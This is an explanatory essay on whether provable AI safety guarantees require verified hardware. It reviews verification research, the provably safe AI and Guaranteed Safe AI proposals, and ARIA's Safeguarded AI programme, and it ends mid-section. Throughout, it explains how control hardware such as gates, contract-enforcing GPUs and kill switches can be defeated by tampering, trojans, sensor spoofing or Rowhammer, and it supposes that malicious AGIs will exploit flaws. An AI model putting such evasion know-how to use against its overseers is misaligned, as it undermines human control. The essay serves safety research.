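# Do provable AI safety guarantees need end-to-end verified hardware?

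## What a safety proof assumes about the computer that runs it

Formal verification checks a computer system by mathematical proof. Engineers write a mathematical model of the system and a specification of what it should do, and a program called a proof checker confirms every step of a proof that the model satisfies the specification. They have applied the method to compilers, operating-system kernels, cryptographic code and processors. Some AI safety researchers now propose to put powerful AI systems behind software verified this way, and others propose to build rule-checking into the chips that run AI. Both proposals need a computer that does exactly what its specification requires. A proof about software cannot guarantee this, because a correct program will still give a wrong result if the processor compares two numbers wrongly. It remains an open question how much of the hardware also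 needs a proof and how much people can reasonably trust without one.

### Proofs concern models

A test checks a program on some inputs, while a proof covers all of them. But logic works only on descriptions, so a theorem about a chip applies to the text that describes it in the proof checker, not to the physical chip.

Cohn's *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* uses the Viper microprocessor to show that a proof covers a description of a chip, not the chip itself. A British Ministry of Defence laboratory designed Viper in the 1980s for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear plant control. The designers wrote formal descriptions of the chip at several levels of detail, and Cohn proved results relating them, finding errors in two of the descriptions in the process. The finished chips did not appear to have these errors, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different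 design texts. That was lucky, since the same loose connection between description and chip could have left a correct description alongside a faulty chip. Translating a design into logic can also introduce errors. In her first formal version of Viper's block diagram, Cohn swapped the names of two signal lines, and she derived plausible-looking results from it before an unsystematic inspection revealed the mistake. It is also impossible to prove that a specification matches what its designers wanted, because intentions, like chips, are not logical objects.

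A guarantee about a real machine therefore has the form of an implication:

A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ ⇒ P

Here P is the property people care about, and each A is an assumption about the machine or its surroundings. *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor* (Lööw, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives a complete example for a program that counts words on a small processor called Silver. Its theorem assumes that the input is no longer than about 5 megabytes, that the memory and other circuitry around the processor behave as modelled, and that the compiled program is in memory at the start. Under these assumptions, the processor eventually halts, having written either the correct output or an initial part of it. The program may run out of memory on the way, so only a successful exit code guarantees that the output is complete.

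An implication stays true when one of its assumptions is false, but it no longer gives a reason to believe P. The worst case is an assumption that nothing could satisfy, and Lööw and colleagues found one in the existing correctness theorem for their compiler, CakeML. Part of the assumption about the machine's initial state was inconsistent, so the theorem, read strictly, applied to no machine. The repair was easy, but nobody had noticed the problem until the team tried to prove the assumption for an actual processor design.

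### A limit check, from source code to silicon

Take a program that sits between an operator and a motor. It receives a number, the speed that the operator has asked for, and passes it on only if it is at most 100. The property P is that no number above 100 ever reaches the motor. (A machine with the power off satisfies P as well. That the motor receives the permitted commands is a separate claim and needs its own proof.)

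In the source code, one line checks that the speed is at most the limit before sending it. A proof about that line assumes that the programming language means what the prover takes it to mean, that the stored limit stays at 100, that nothing else in the machine writes to the motor, and that the motor's controller reads numbers the way the program does. Suppose the program reads the speed as a signed 32-bit number and the controller reads the same 32 bits as unsigned. Thirty-two ones are then −1 to the program, which sends the command, and 4,294,967,295 to the controller. The motor would get this command even if the program and controller could each be proved correct separately. Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021), in *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, trace many such bugs to developers of adjacent layers who work under subtly different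 assumptions. They propose verifying both layers against one shared formal model of the interface.

The compiler then turns the line into a few machine instructions that load the speed, compare it with 100, and skip the sending step if it is greater. The source-level proof carries over to these instructions, the compiled binary, only if the compiler preserved the line's meaning. One way to establish this is to prove the compiler correct once, as the CakeML project did. Another is to check the compiler's output each time. According to *What the Proofs Assume*, which sets out the assumptions behind the proofs of the seL4 operating-system kernel, an automatic tool does this check for the kernel on some processor families, so the proofs there no longer depend on trusting the compiler.

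The instruction set specifies how each machine instruction affects the processor's registers and memory. A proof about a binary assumes that the processor follows this specification, and many of the strongest software proofs stop there. *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2024) covers all the software on a small demonstration server, and its final theorem depends on the meaning of no programming language except machine language. Such proofs don't show that a given chip follows the specification. According to *Sockeye* (2025), a paper on a language for analysing hardware documentation, a chip can deviate from its manual and a manual can be ambiguous, so programmers who follow it faithfully can still produce insecure software.

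The register-transfer level (RTL), which is below the instruction set, describes the chip as registers and the logic between them. At this level, the comparison with 100 is an arithmetic circuit plus the control logic that feeds it. A correctness proof for a simple processor typically shows that, for any number n of instructions, there is some number of clock cycles after which the registers and memory hold what the instruction set prescribes after n instructions. The proof also needs to cover the circuit that does the comparison. Cohn explains that in one completed stage of the Viper work, both models used the same symbol for the arithmetic unit, so the proof never examined what the unit computed and would have succeeded equally well for a chip that compares numbers wrongly. Verification at that level gives almost no assurance about the limit check, which is why Cohn insists that people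 always name the level when they use the word "verified".

Design tools next translate the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates (or their equivalents) and the connections between them. Further tools then give every element a position and every connection a route. Lööw (2021) warns that the usual tools contain bugs, and that two tools can interpret the same Verilog, the most widely used hardware description language, slightly differently, so a theorem proved under one interpretation can fail under the other. Lööw's Lutsig is a compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof that translates a subset of Verilog into a netlist for a kind of FPGA, a chip whose logic users can configure after manufacture. Unverified tools still do the placement and routing and produce the final configuration file.

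At the lowest layer, the silicon, a group of transistors works as a logic gate only if its voltages settle before the next clock tick, its temperature and supply voltage stay within the permitted range, and the material has no defects. There is no lower-level description to prove these conditions against, so the evidence for them comes from measurement and inspection. seL4's developers acknowledge that however far the proofs go, some assumptions about the physical world remain, and people have to validate them by other means.

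The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure could break the guarantee. For the limit check, it includes the program, the processor, the memory and the code that loads the program at start-up. It also includes any device that can write to memory without going through the processor, since a faulty network card could overwrite the limit of 100 with 1,000. Residual trust is what people must still believe without proof. Proving the processor's design correct does not remove the processor from the trusted computing base, because a faulty processor could still break the guarantee. But the proof reduces the residual trust from "this processor works" to "this chip behaves like its RTL". Verification researchers often use "trusted computing base" for both ideas. Lööw and colleagues, for instance, count the proof checker and the top and bottom layers of their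 system but leave out the layers in between, for which they have proofs. The top layer still needs trust because if the safe limit were really 80, every proof about 100 would be valid but would not show that the system is safe.

End-to-end verified hardware means hardware and software joined by connected proofs, from the top-level claim down to the processor's logic design or gates. The proofs cover the chip's design but not the physical chip.

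### Four claims in one

Software proofs usually cover everything under the instruction set with a single assumption, that the hardware is correct. That assumption runs together four claims, any of which can be false while the other three are true:

- The design meets its specification. In the limit check, the comparison circuit as drawn gives the right answer for every pair of numbers.
- The manufacturer made the chip as designed.
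- The chip has not failed since.
- Nobody has tampered with it.

A design-level proof, meaning a proof about the chip's design description, shows only that the design meets its specification. That is still useful, because some serious flaws are in the design itself. *Sockeye* describes one, the Sinkclose bug in AMD processors, which let an operating-system kernel run arbitrary code in a specially privileged processor mode. But such a proof can't cover behavior that the specification omits. Viper's top-level specification left out what happens when an operator resets the chip, so no proof against it could show that Viper resets properly. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks extracted secrets through side effects of how processors execute instructions ahead of time. The instructions still gave the results that the manual prescribes, so a proof covering only those results would have missed the leak.

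Designers can put more into the specification. Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues did this in *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* for hardware security modules, small devices that hold cryptographic keys and sign or hash data on request. They proved that one module, with 2,300 lines of code running on hardware described in 13,500 lines of Verilog, reveals nothing beyond what a 40-line specification allows, even through timing. The adversary in their model can set every input wire and read every output wire at each clock cycle. The model leaves out heat, power draw and electromagnetic radiation, through which a physical chip can also leak information.

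Manufacturing involves people and machines that the design files don't describe. *Building a Trustworthy Computing Platform* (Somlo, 2019) distinguishes flaws in the design source from two dangers that arise later. A compromised tool chain can turn clean source into malicious masks (the stencils for printing the circuit), and a foundry can add a hidden circuit of its own, known as a hardware trojan. A verified compiler such as Lutsig removes part of the tool-chain risk, but it can't prevent trojans added by the foundry or ordinary manufacturing defects in the comparison circuit.

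A chip made without defects can still fail later. Parts wear out, and a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, in which case, seL4's developers warn, their proof's predictions no longer apply. Designers can include faults in the model and prove, for example, that a memory with error-correcting codes repairs any single flipped bit. This is still a theorem about the design, and it adds the assumption that real faults flip only one bit at a time. Tampering differs from failure because someone chooses the fault. An attacker who can reach the board may disturb the power supply at the exact moment of the comparison, and the motor's owner can learn little about that risk from a failure rate measured on undisturbed chips.

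### Where most proofs stop

Complete or nearly complete chains of proof from software down to a processor design exist, all for small research or embedded processors. The FM9001 had one by the early 1990s, and the Verisoft project built another in the 2000s, though its translation into Verilog was unverified. CakeML on Silver followed in 2019 and Bedrock2 software on a Kami processor in 2021. The small size of these processors limits what the proofs establish. Silver runs its instructions strictly in order, without the overlapping execution that makes commercial processors fast, and Lööw and colleagues report that it took about four hours to compile a one-line program that a modern Intel processor compiles in two or three seconds. Athalye and colleagues expect that verifying high-performance processors, which reorder instructions as they run, would require new ideas and techniques. Silver's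 users must also trust the commercial tool that configures the FPGA, the FPGA and its memory chips, and a Python script that loads the program from a neighbouring processor.

Erbsen and colleagues remark that few projects have verified every interface in a system. Researchers usually prove the software correct and state the correctness of the hardware as an assumption. A good example comes from confidential computing, which lets customers run programs on a cloud company's machines without exposing their data to the company's software. Each customer's program runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, and a small program called a security monitor isolates the virtual machines from one another and from the cloud's control software. *Towards a Formally Verified Security Monitor for VM-based Confidential Computing* (Ozga, Hunt and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for proving such a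 monitor correct and presents part of the formal model and an outline of the proof for one component.

The component hands out pages of memory, and the claim is that two virtual machines can never own the same page. At start-up the monitor creates exactly one token per page, and a program must hold the token to use the page. Two virtual machines could own the same address only if they held the same token, which the programming language Rust forbids, or two tokens for overlapping pages, which the start-up routine never creates.

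The token argument does not cover the circuit that blocks a stray memory access. For that, Ozga and colleagues rely on eight axioms about the hardware. Among them are that the memory isolation unit can deny any access to protected addresses, whether from the processor or from an attached device, that the processor can erase every internal trace of the previous program, and that nobody untrusted can alter the first code to run after a reset. Ozga and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the processor, memory and wiring, and consider faults only where the hardware itself corrects them. They state that someone must verify the hardware separately before the proof of the whole system is complete. If the isolation unit has a design error, one customer can still read another's data even though the token argument is valid.

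When the paper appeared, RISC-V, the open instruction set for which the team wrote its monitor, had no ratified specification covering two of the eight axioms. One is about protected start-up code, and the other is about the secret number from which the chip derives its signing key. A hardware team trying to prove that its design satisfied these two axioms would have had no agreed standard to prove it against.

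## The case for provable hardware in provably safe AI proposals

Most verification projects assume that the hardware is correct. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want engineers to prove that it is. They expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, to outdo the best human hackers. They argue that people can be sure of controlling AGI only if it runs on machines that provably cannot break a formal rule.

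### Programs that carry proofs

The proposal builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in a 1998 thesis. A programmer ships a program with a formal proof that it will satisfy a given specification, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. The recipient doesn't have to trust the programmer, because a wrong proof fails the check. Necula originally applied the method to modest properties such as type safety (roughly, that a program never mistakes one kind of data for another). Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend it to the behaviour of advanced AI. AI systems would write the programs and the proofs, and people would control the specifications and the proof checker. The checker can be short, and they cite one for the Metamath proof system that takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

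Their remaining terms describe how the check is enforced. A provably compliant system is one that provably meets a formal specification, and it can consist of hardware, software, people or a mixture. Under a provable contract, secure hardware allows a physical action only after checking compliance with the specification, for instance by verifying a signature or a proof. Provably compliant hardware is hardware that operates under such a contract. Provable meta-contracts restrict how people create or change other contracts, for example by setting a voting procedure for amendments.

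A GPU of this kind could run only code with a proof that it meets the GPU's specification. In the limit check example, the rule is that no number above 100 may reach the motor. When someone loads a program and its proof, the chip checks that the proof is about that exact program and rule and that every step is valid, and only then starts the program. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the effect to a law of physics, since the software could no more get around the rule than an engineer could build a perpetual motion machine.

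They would put such checks at every stage of a dangerous activity. In their bioterrorism scenario, data centres would not run uncertified AI programs, chip plants would not sell GPUs without the checks, and DNA synthesis machines and drones would not operate without a proof of safety. Nuclear weapons and biological laboratories would get the checks first, followed by GPUs, the factories that make them and those factories' supply chains. GPUs that enforce contracts could also use a built-in clock to stop a program from running after a set date, or a GPS module to restrict where it runs. The chips could also require a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, which a regulator could cut off.

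Tegmark and Omohundro expect neural networks to discover the algorithms and other AI tools to turn these into ordinary code. This code would be deployed instead of the neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify.

### The hardware problems they leave open

Early in the paper, Tegmark and Omohundro write that proofs can be checked "with inexpensive, extremely reliable hardware". But the challenge problems at the end include building a framework for provably compliant hardware, so the hardware meant to enforce the rest of the proposal was still a research goal in 2023.

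Tegmark and Omohundro want a formalism for hardware as rigorous as the existing one for software. This is difficult because a physical device only approximates a computation. In a chip's digital description, a wire carries 0 or 1, but the actual wire has a voltage that varies continuously. Someone has to bound the error in this approximation and work out what the bound implies for the device's behaviour. Tegmark and Omohundro want the same treatment for locks, motors and DNA synthesizers.

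Tampering is a separate problem. They locate the core of the system's security in the hardware that checks proofs, which makes that hardware the obvious target. They concede that an adversary who spends enough energy can probably destroy any device, so they aim for one that detects an attack and leaks nothing. Sensors for temperature, electromagnetic fields, acceleration and pressure would feed a formal rule for when to warn other devices and when to erase the cryptographic keys (zeroisation). Ideally, a proof would show that the device detects "every physically possible attack". They acknowledge that an attacker who only wants to stop the machine can trigger the erasure on purpose.

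A contract is also only as reliable as the measurements it uses. For example, a GPU restricted to one country will run anywhere if someone can feed its GPS module a false position. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest comparing several sensors, and they call for a formal framework to quantify how reliable the combined reading is.

Finally, a chip may contain a hardware trojan. Tegmark and Omohundro cite one built around a hidden capacitor. Each use of a rare instruction charges the capacitor a little, until the charge eventually opens a backdoor. One remedy is provably protected manufacturing, with a record of where the chip has been since. Another, which they call design for transparency, is to lay out chips so that available instruments are guaranteed to detect any alteration above a certain size.

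Tegmark and Omohundro want much more than end-to-end verified hardware, which covers only the design. They also want proofs that the manufacturer built the chip as designed and that nobody can tamper with it unnoticed.

### The argument in steps

Tegmark and Omohundro don't lay out their case for provable hardware as a formal argument, but it amounts to this:

1. A sufficiently capable adversary finds and exploits any flaw that exists.
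2. If a safety property has no proof, there is a way to violate it.
3. A software guarantee fails if the hardware underneath fails.
4. So the hardware that enforces safety must be provable as well.

If a capable adversary could literally find every flaw, Tegmark and Omohundro's own proposal would fail. Its provable contracts rely on digital signatures, and anyone can forge a signature by guessing the secret key. With a 256-bit key, only about one guess in 10⁷⁷ is right, so a successful attack exists but nobody has the computing power to find it. Cryptographers therefore prove only that an attacker with limited computing power has a negligible chance of success, and even this proof usually assumes that some mathematical problem is hard. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware proofs in the style of theoretical cryptography, and they call it "very likely", not certain, that malicious AGIs will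 find the vulnerabilities in a system without a safety proof. They would presumably accept the weaker premise that an adversary finds whatever flaws its computing power and physical access allow. This is plausible for design errors, since an attacker who has the design files can search for a counterexample with the same tools that engineers use to search for a proof. It is less plausible for an attack that requires holding a probe to a circuit board in a guarded building.

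For the claim that an unproved property can be violated, they appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem and to the fact that even the largest computer has only finitely many states. The theorem is about first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics. Let T be a list of axioms and P a statement. If P is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies T, then P has a proof from T. Equivalently:

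P has no proof from T ⇒ some structure satisfies T but not P

Tegmark and Omohundro treat that structure as a way to attack the device. But the structure only has to satisfy the axioms, so it matches the actual device only if the axioms describe the device completely and correctly. Suppose T describes the limit-check program and the processor but doesn't specify which other devices can write to memory. Then the safety property can't be proved from T, because T allows for a network card that overwrites the limit of 100. If the actual machine has no network card, nobody can violate the property this way, even though it still can't be proved from T. Axioms can also be false. If T states that a memory cell changes only when the program writes to it, the property may well be provable, but an attacker who can flip the cell by some other means will still violate it.

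The argument relies more on the machine having finitely many states than on Gödel. If the axioms specify every state of a finite machine and every step between states, then in principle someone can list all the states that the machine can reach. The list proves that the machine follows the rule unless it includes a state that breaks it, in which case the path to that state is an attack. But the list can be impossibly long, since one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. Engineers avoid listing them by finding an invariant, a fact such as "the stored limit is 100" that every instruction preserves and that gives a short proof. However, nothing guarantees that every safe design has a short proof. Some proofs may be too long for anyone to find or even write down, and a checker that runs in time proportional to the proof's length doesn't solve that problem.

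Tegmark and Omohundro accept that the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, but they hope that AI systems will break proofs into pieces. If each step offers two choices, searching for two proofs of n steps each means looking through 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ candidates, while searching for a single proof twice as long means looking through 2²ⁿ. With n = 50, that is about 2 × 10¹⁵ candidates instead of 10³⁰. The saving depends on finding a good intermediate statement at which to split the proof.

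Applying the argument to a chip raises a further problem, because only the chip's digital description has finitely many states. To apply the conclusion to the physical chip, one must first bound how far the chip can depart from that description, and Tegmark and Omohundro list the hardware framework for doing this as unsolved. Their second premise is therefore fairly secure for software and chip designs, but weakest for the physical devices that the argument needs it to cover.

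If every safe finite machine has a proof of its safety, then a safe chip has one whether or not anybody finds it. So even where this premise holds, it doesn't show that safety requires finding the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro grant that infrastructure could in theory be safe without explicit proofs. They want explicit proofs because people would otherwise have to rely on beliefs and evidence, which a clever adversary can manipulate. This is a serious concern, but it is about what people can know about a machine, not whether the machine is safe. The same problem also affects proofs about hardware to some extent, because people can only support the axioms in such a proof with measurements and inspections, which an adversary can try to manipulate too.

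The premise about hardware failure is the least controversial of the three. Some failures are harmless, since a processor that stops working still stays within the limit, but many would break the guarantee. This premise implies only that the hardware has to work. The demand for a proof comes entirely from the other two premises. Weaker versions of those premises support only a weaker conclusion, that the hardware must withstand the attacks an adversary can actually find and carry out. Proving the design correct is one way to gain confidence that the hardware meets part of that requirement.

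### Guaranteed Safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro joined fifteen other researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, in writing a broader proposal (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that three components produce together. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification sets out which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides evidence that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

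Their formal definition consists of four objects, ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩. The policy π takes everything the system has observed and done and returns a probability distribution over its next action. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, because the modeller may not know which distribution is right. The specification ψ gives each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the system never breaks a rule. The verifier V computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range.

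None of the four objects represents hardware. The policy is a mathematical function, and the definition assumes a computer that carries it out and a computer that runs the verifier. But Dalrymple and colleagues introduce the definition by describing systems made up of an AI agent and "other physical, hardware, and software components", and they require the world model to cover every effect relevant to the specification. A modeller could therefore include chip faults, for example with a world model in which the motor sometimes receives a different number from the one the policy chose. The guarantee would then account for those faults without anyone having to prove that they never happen. Faults in the verifier's own computer are harder to handle this way, because they corrupt the calculation of the guarantee and not just the events it describes.

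The guarantee need not be absolute. Dalrymple and colleagues accept a formal proof, a sound upper bound on the probability of violating the specification, or, where neither is available, an estimate that converges on such a bound as the computation runs longer. They rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10 and count the top three levels as strong. Level 8 requires testing with a known formula for how much of the system the tests have covered, but no proof of safety. In a footnote, they also calculate how a small chance of error in the world model at each step lowers the guarantee over many steps. Hardware with a known failure rate can fit into this scheme. The challenge problems in the 2023 paper also include proofs that bad outcomes have probabilities below a given limit. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says that AGI should be illegal without provable safety bounds, or at least quantitative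 ones.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss provable hardware in a passage on how to write safety specifications. They call it a "complementary approach", so a system can meet the definition of guaranteed safe AI without it. The approach uses a hierarchy of specifications for provably compliant systems that goes "all the way down to the physical level". Engineers would start with simple modules, including sensors, actuators, memory devices and microprocessors. Each module would have a physics-based proof that it meets its specification and a protocol guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering. Engineers would then assemble the modules into larger systems and build the proofs for those systems from the proofs for the modules.

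They recommend the approach because attackers have broken some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware, and they cite a retrospective on Rowhammer. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads one row of memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. This is a real case of the false axiom about memory described above, in which a valid software proof rests on a mistaken assumption about a chip. The remedy may not have to be another proof, since a manufacturer might also test the memory more thoroughly or add circuits that correct the errors.

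Elsewhere, the paper assumes that hardware is secure. In an example about managing a computing centre, the specification covers efficient allocation, legal limits on computing power and protection against break-ins, while the world model includes "cryptographically secured hardware". Every guarantee in that example depends on the hardware being as secure as modelled. Dalrymple and colleagues also think that limited tools such as geofencing and remote kill switches may be feasible even if the most ambitious versions of their agenda are not.

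### Can a proof reach a physical machine?

Doubts about such proofs predate both papers. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worried that a safety proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories.

Dickson (2024) makes a more practical case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that no engineered system today comes with a proof about its physical behaviour of the kind these proposals envisage. For example, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that the onboard software for the Perseverance rover's 2021 Mars landing would not fail because of its own bugs. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or that the program would survive a short circuit or a defective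 transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk in place.

Much of Dickson's case is about biology. He argues that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect people would require simulating a human body of some 36 trillion cells, but in 2022 a leading research team simulated a single minimal cell for 20 minutes of its life. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar complaint in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, comparing the modelling that some proposals need to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He welcomes formally verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

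These objections are weaker when applied to hardware. Engineers design transistors to act as simple switches and discard many of the chips whose transistors don't, whereas nobody designed human cells to fit a model. The defective transistor is a better objection, because a chip with one departs from a model that describes most chips very well.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, replied to Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She mainly argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model might include only an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature, which can be correct even if nobody can predict the temperature itself. Formal methods researchers call a model a sound overapproximation if it allows for everything the real system might do, and perhaps for some things the system never does. If a safety property holds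 for all of these possibilities, it holds for the real system. Chip designers already reason this way. They don't need to know the exact voltage on a wire, only that it will be high enough to count as a 1 before the next clock tick.

The hard part is showing that the real system stays within the bounds, which a proof inside the model can't do. Ammann also proposes a monitor that compares the running system with the model and switches to a more cautious backup when the two diverge. However, the monitor helps with hardware problems only if the chip it runs on is working.

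Ammann also rejects the choice between a 0% failure rate and a mere estimate, since a proof can establish that the probability of failure is at most 1%. She limits the approach to AI systems that are more capable than today's safety methods can handle but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. This deals with much of Goertzel's worry, but only by dropping the assumption that the adversary will find every flaw, so it will not satisfy readers who find that assumption compelling.

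Dickson's most telling question about hardware is "how do we know that the machine described by the proof is this machine". The real machine's wires and transistors might differ from those in the proof because of a defect or a deliberate backdoor. Ammann answers that cryptographic authentication can tie a proof to a specified system, perhaps with the help of flexHEG, a proposal for hardware that enforces rules on AI chips. But a signature can show only that nobody has altered the proof and that a device holding a particular key signed a message, not that the device's transistors match the design. A chip with an extra hidden circuit could hold the same key and produce the same signature. Ammann concedes that real confidence also requires trusting that nobody has tampered with the hardware. So Dickson's objection stands on this question, at least until someone has a reliable way to inspect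 the chip or control how it was made.

Ammann nonetheless gives hardware more prominence than the 2024 paper did. She lists verified hardware among the applications that could reduce near-term risks and describes it as a requirement for "virtually any high-assurance application".

Dickson also argues that proofs that a drone can't crash would be worth a great deal of money, so some would exist by now if they were remotely practical. Tegmark and Omohundro had addressed a related objection in their 2023 paper, that automated program verification might take decades. They replied that most AI researchers had recently expected GPT-4's abilities to take decades too. Past experience is a poor guide if AI systems are rapidly getting better at mathematics, and attackers with better AI tools give defenders more reason to try. But this reply mainly concerns the search for proofs, which used to take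 years of expert labour. Finding proofs faster doesn't establish that a chip matches its description. Dickson thinks many of the greatest difficulties lie in modelling and specification rather than proving. Ammann expects AI to help with those as well, by drafting parts of a model and generating counterexamples, while human experts check the result.

### What the Safeguarded AI programme plans for hardware

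Safeguarded AI, a programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run since mid-2024, is the largest test of these ideas named in this debate. ARIA described the programme's original centrepiece as a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and mathematical proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. Dalrymple led the programme in that early phase.

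In May 2026 Ammann, as programme director, set out a new version of the plan in *Safeguarded AI*. AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so ARIA moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for formal modelling and verification. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping people build secure software, hardware and infrastructure.

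The new plan treats hardware as something to verify. Possible applications include verifying processors and their memory systems, checking RTL designs against architectural specifications, and checking firmware against models of the hardware. These would be proofs about designs, far short of the physics-based proofs and guaranteed tamper detection that Tegmark and Omohundro asked for. In an earlier update, ARIA expected the first efforts to focus on "cybersecurity and microelectronics". Ammann now names cybersecurity as the initial focus and postpones verifying code against hardware models until the tools mature.

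The plan also does not make verified hardware a condition for the programme's other guarantees. It includes a database that would accept a theorem only with a valid proof, so that every stored theorem is true "modulo the proof checker and its axioms". The computer running the checker also has to work, but Ammann's caveat does not include it.

Dickson's question about the identity of the machine has become one of the programme's open problems. Ammann writes that people who rely on someone else's proof need good reason to believe that it is about the system in front of them. She says that zero-knowledge proofs (which convince a checker without revealing the underlying data), confidential computing and supply-chain security are relevant, but that adapting them to this problem will take further work.

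## How much hardware each kind of safety claim depends on

A chip belongs to the trusted computing base if the worst thing it could do might make the guarantee false, so the answer depends on the guarantee as well as the machine. This matters most for accelerators, the GPUs and other chips that do the large matrix calculations of AI training and inference, because they are far more complex than the small processors that have complete correctness proofs. Some safety claims would hold whatever the accelerator did, while others can fail because of ordinary rounding.

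### Checking a proof

The claim that a file contains a valid proof of a given theorem depends, at minimum, on one processor to run the proof checker, the processor's memory, and the connection that carries the result to whoever acts on it. Even if a cluster of accelerators spent weeks finding the proof, none of them has to work correctly, because the checker will reject an invalid proof. The processor can be small and slow, so existing verified processors might be enough. The software should be small too. The Metamath checker that Tegmark and Omohundro cite is short, but it runs on a Python interpreter, a much larger program that we would also have to trust.

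Many hardware faults would be harmless here. A fault that makes the checker reject a valid proof wastes time but doesn't lead anyone to accept a false theorem. The dangerous faults turn a rejection into an acceptance or change the theorem in memory. Suppose the theorem says that a program keeps the motor's speed at or below 100. In eight bits, 100 is 01100100, and flipping the first bit gives 228. The checker could then accept a valid proof that the program keeps the speed at or below 228. Anyone who suspects such a fault can check the same file again on another machine.

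A chip that enforces a provable contract must run exactly the program whose proof it checked, so the guarantee also depends on trusting everything that could alter the program between the check and its execution.

### Passing every action through a gate

The limit check is an example of a gate, a component that every action must pass through before it takes effect. Suppose an AI system running on an accelerator chooses the speed that the gate checks. Even if an attacker fully controls the accelerator, no number above 100 reaches the motor, provided the accelerator has no other route to the motor. The trusted hardware consists of the gate's processor and memory, the wiring to the motor, and whatever blocks the accelerator's access to these parts. On an ordinary computer, the hardware that blocks access includes the circuit that restricts which parts of memory an attached device can write to.

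Separate hardware avoids much of this problem. Yao, Seyed Talebi and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Trust with Exclusively-Used Physically-Isolated Hardware*, built a prototype smartphone from several domains, each with its own processor and memory. One domain runs an ordinary operating system and its apps, others run security-critical programs, and each input or output device has its own domain. The domains communicate only through small hardware queues called mailboxes. Several domains may be wired to the same mailbox, but a switch inside it lets only one use it at a time.

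Yao and colleagues call a part strongly trusted if it must work correctly even when an attacker chooses its inputs, and weakly trusted if it only has to work on ordinary inputs. A processor only has to be weakly trusted if it runs one security-critical program at a time and returns to a clean state before and after each one. The main processor, which runs the ordinary apps, doesn't have to be trusted for those programs to be secure.

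Four of the new hardware components need strong trust: the mailbox, an arbiter that controls direct access to memory, a reset guard that stops anyone from restarting a domain while a program is using it, and the read-only memory that holds the start-up code. Their design takes 1,630 lines of Verilog and 800 lines of Python. Yao and colleagues verified it by k-induction. In this method, a tool shows that a property holds for the first k clock cycles, and that whenever it has held for k cycles in a row, it holds in the next, so it always holds. The team proved, for example, that a domain without access to a mailbox cannot read or write the messages in it.

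These proofs cover the design of the four components but not the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip used to verify which software was loaded. The chip also needs strong trust, which Yao and colleagues justify by calling it a mature technology. They exclude physical attacks. Even hardware that needed only weak trust caused a problem when the prototype's network data became corrupted. They blamed a bug in a vendor's closed-source Ethernet circuit and worked around it by adding a delay.

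The design would need one change to serve as a permanent gate: a fixed connection from the gate to the motor. Access to a mailbox lasts for a limited session and then returns to a resource manager that the other domains don't trust. If the motor accepted commands from whichever domain held its mailbox, the manager could send it any number between sessions. The gate program would also have to be highly trustworthy, since it reads whatever the accelerator sends.

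The processors in such a design are slow, but that matters little for comparing two numbers. In one of the prototype's secure domains, a program took 2.37 seconds to read a 1 MB file, compute a short digest of it and send the digest to a server. A similar program on the main processor took 0.23 seconds. Yao and colleagues estimate that the extra hardware would add 1–2% to the cost of a modern phone chip.

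### Hiding data from an untrusted processor

A gate controls only the paths that its designers know about, and a hostile chip can leak a secret through many others, such as the timing of permitted messages. Tan, Fisseha and colleagues (2023) verified sequestered encryption, a design that never gives the main processor the secret in readable form, in *Security Verification of Low-Trust Architectures*. To add two secret numbers, the processor sends their encrypted versions to a small hardware unit. The unit decrypts and adds them, attaches a fresh 64-bit random number to the sum, and encrypts the two together.

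The unit has no instruction that outputs a decrypted value. It also has none that branches on a secret, because an observer could learn the secret from which branch the program took. Programmers instead use a conditional move, which writes a newly encrypted value to the same place whichever option it selects.

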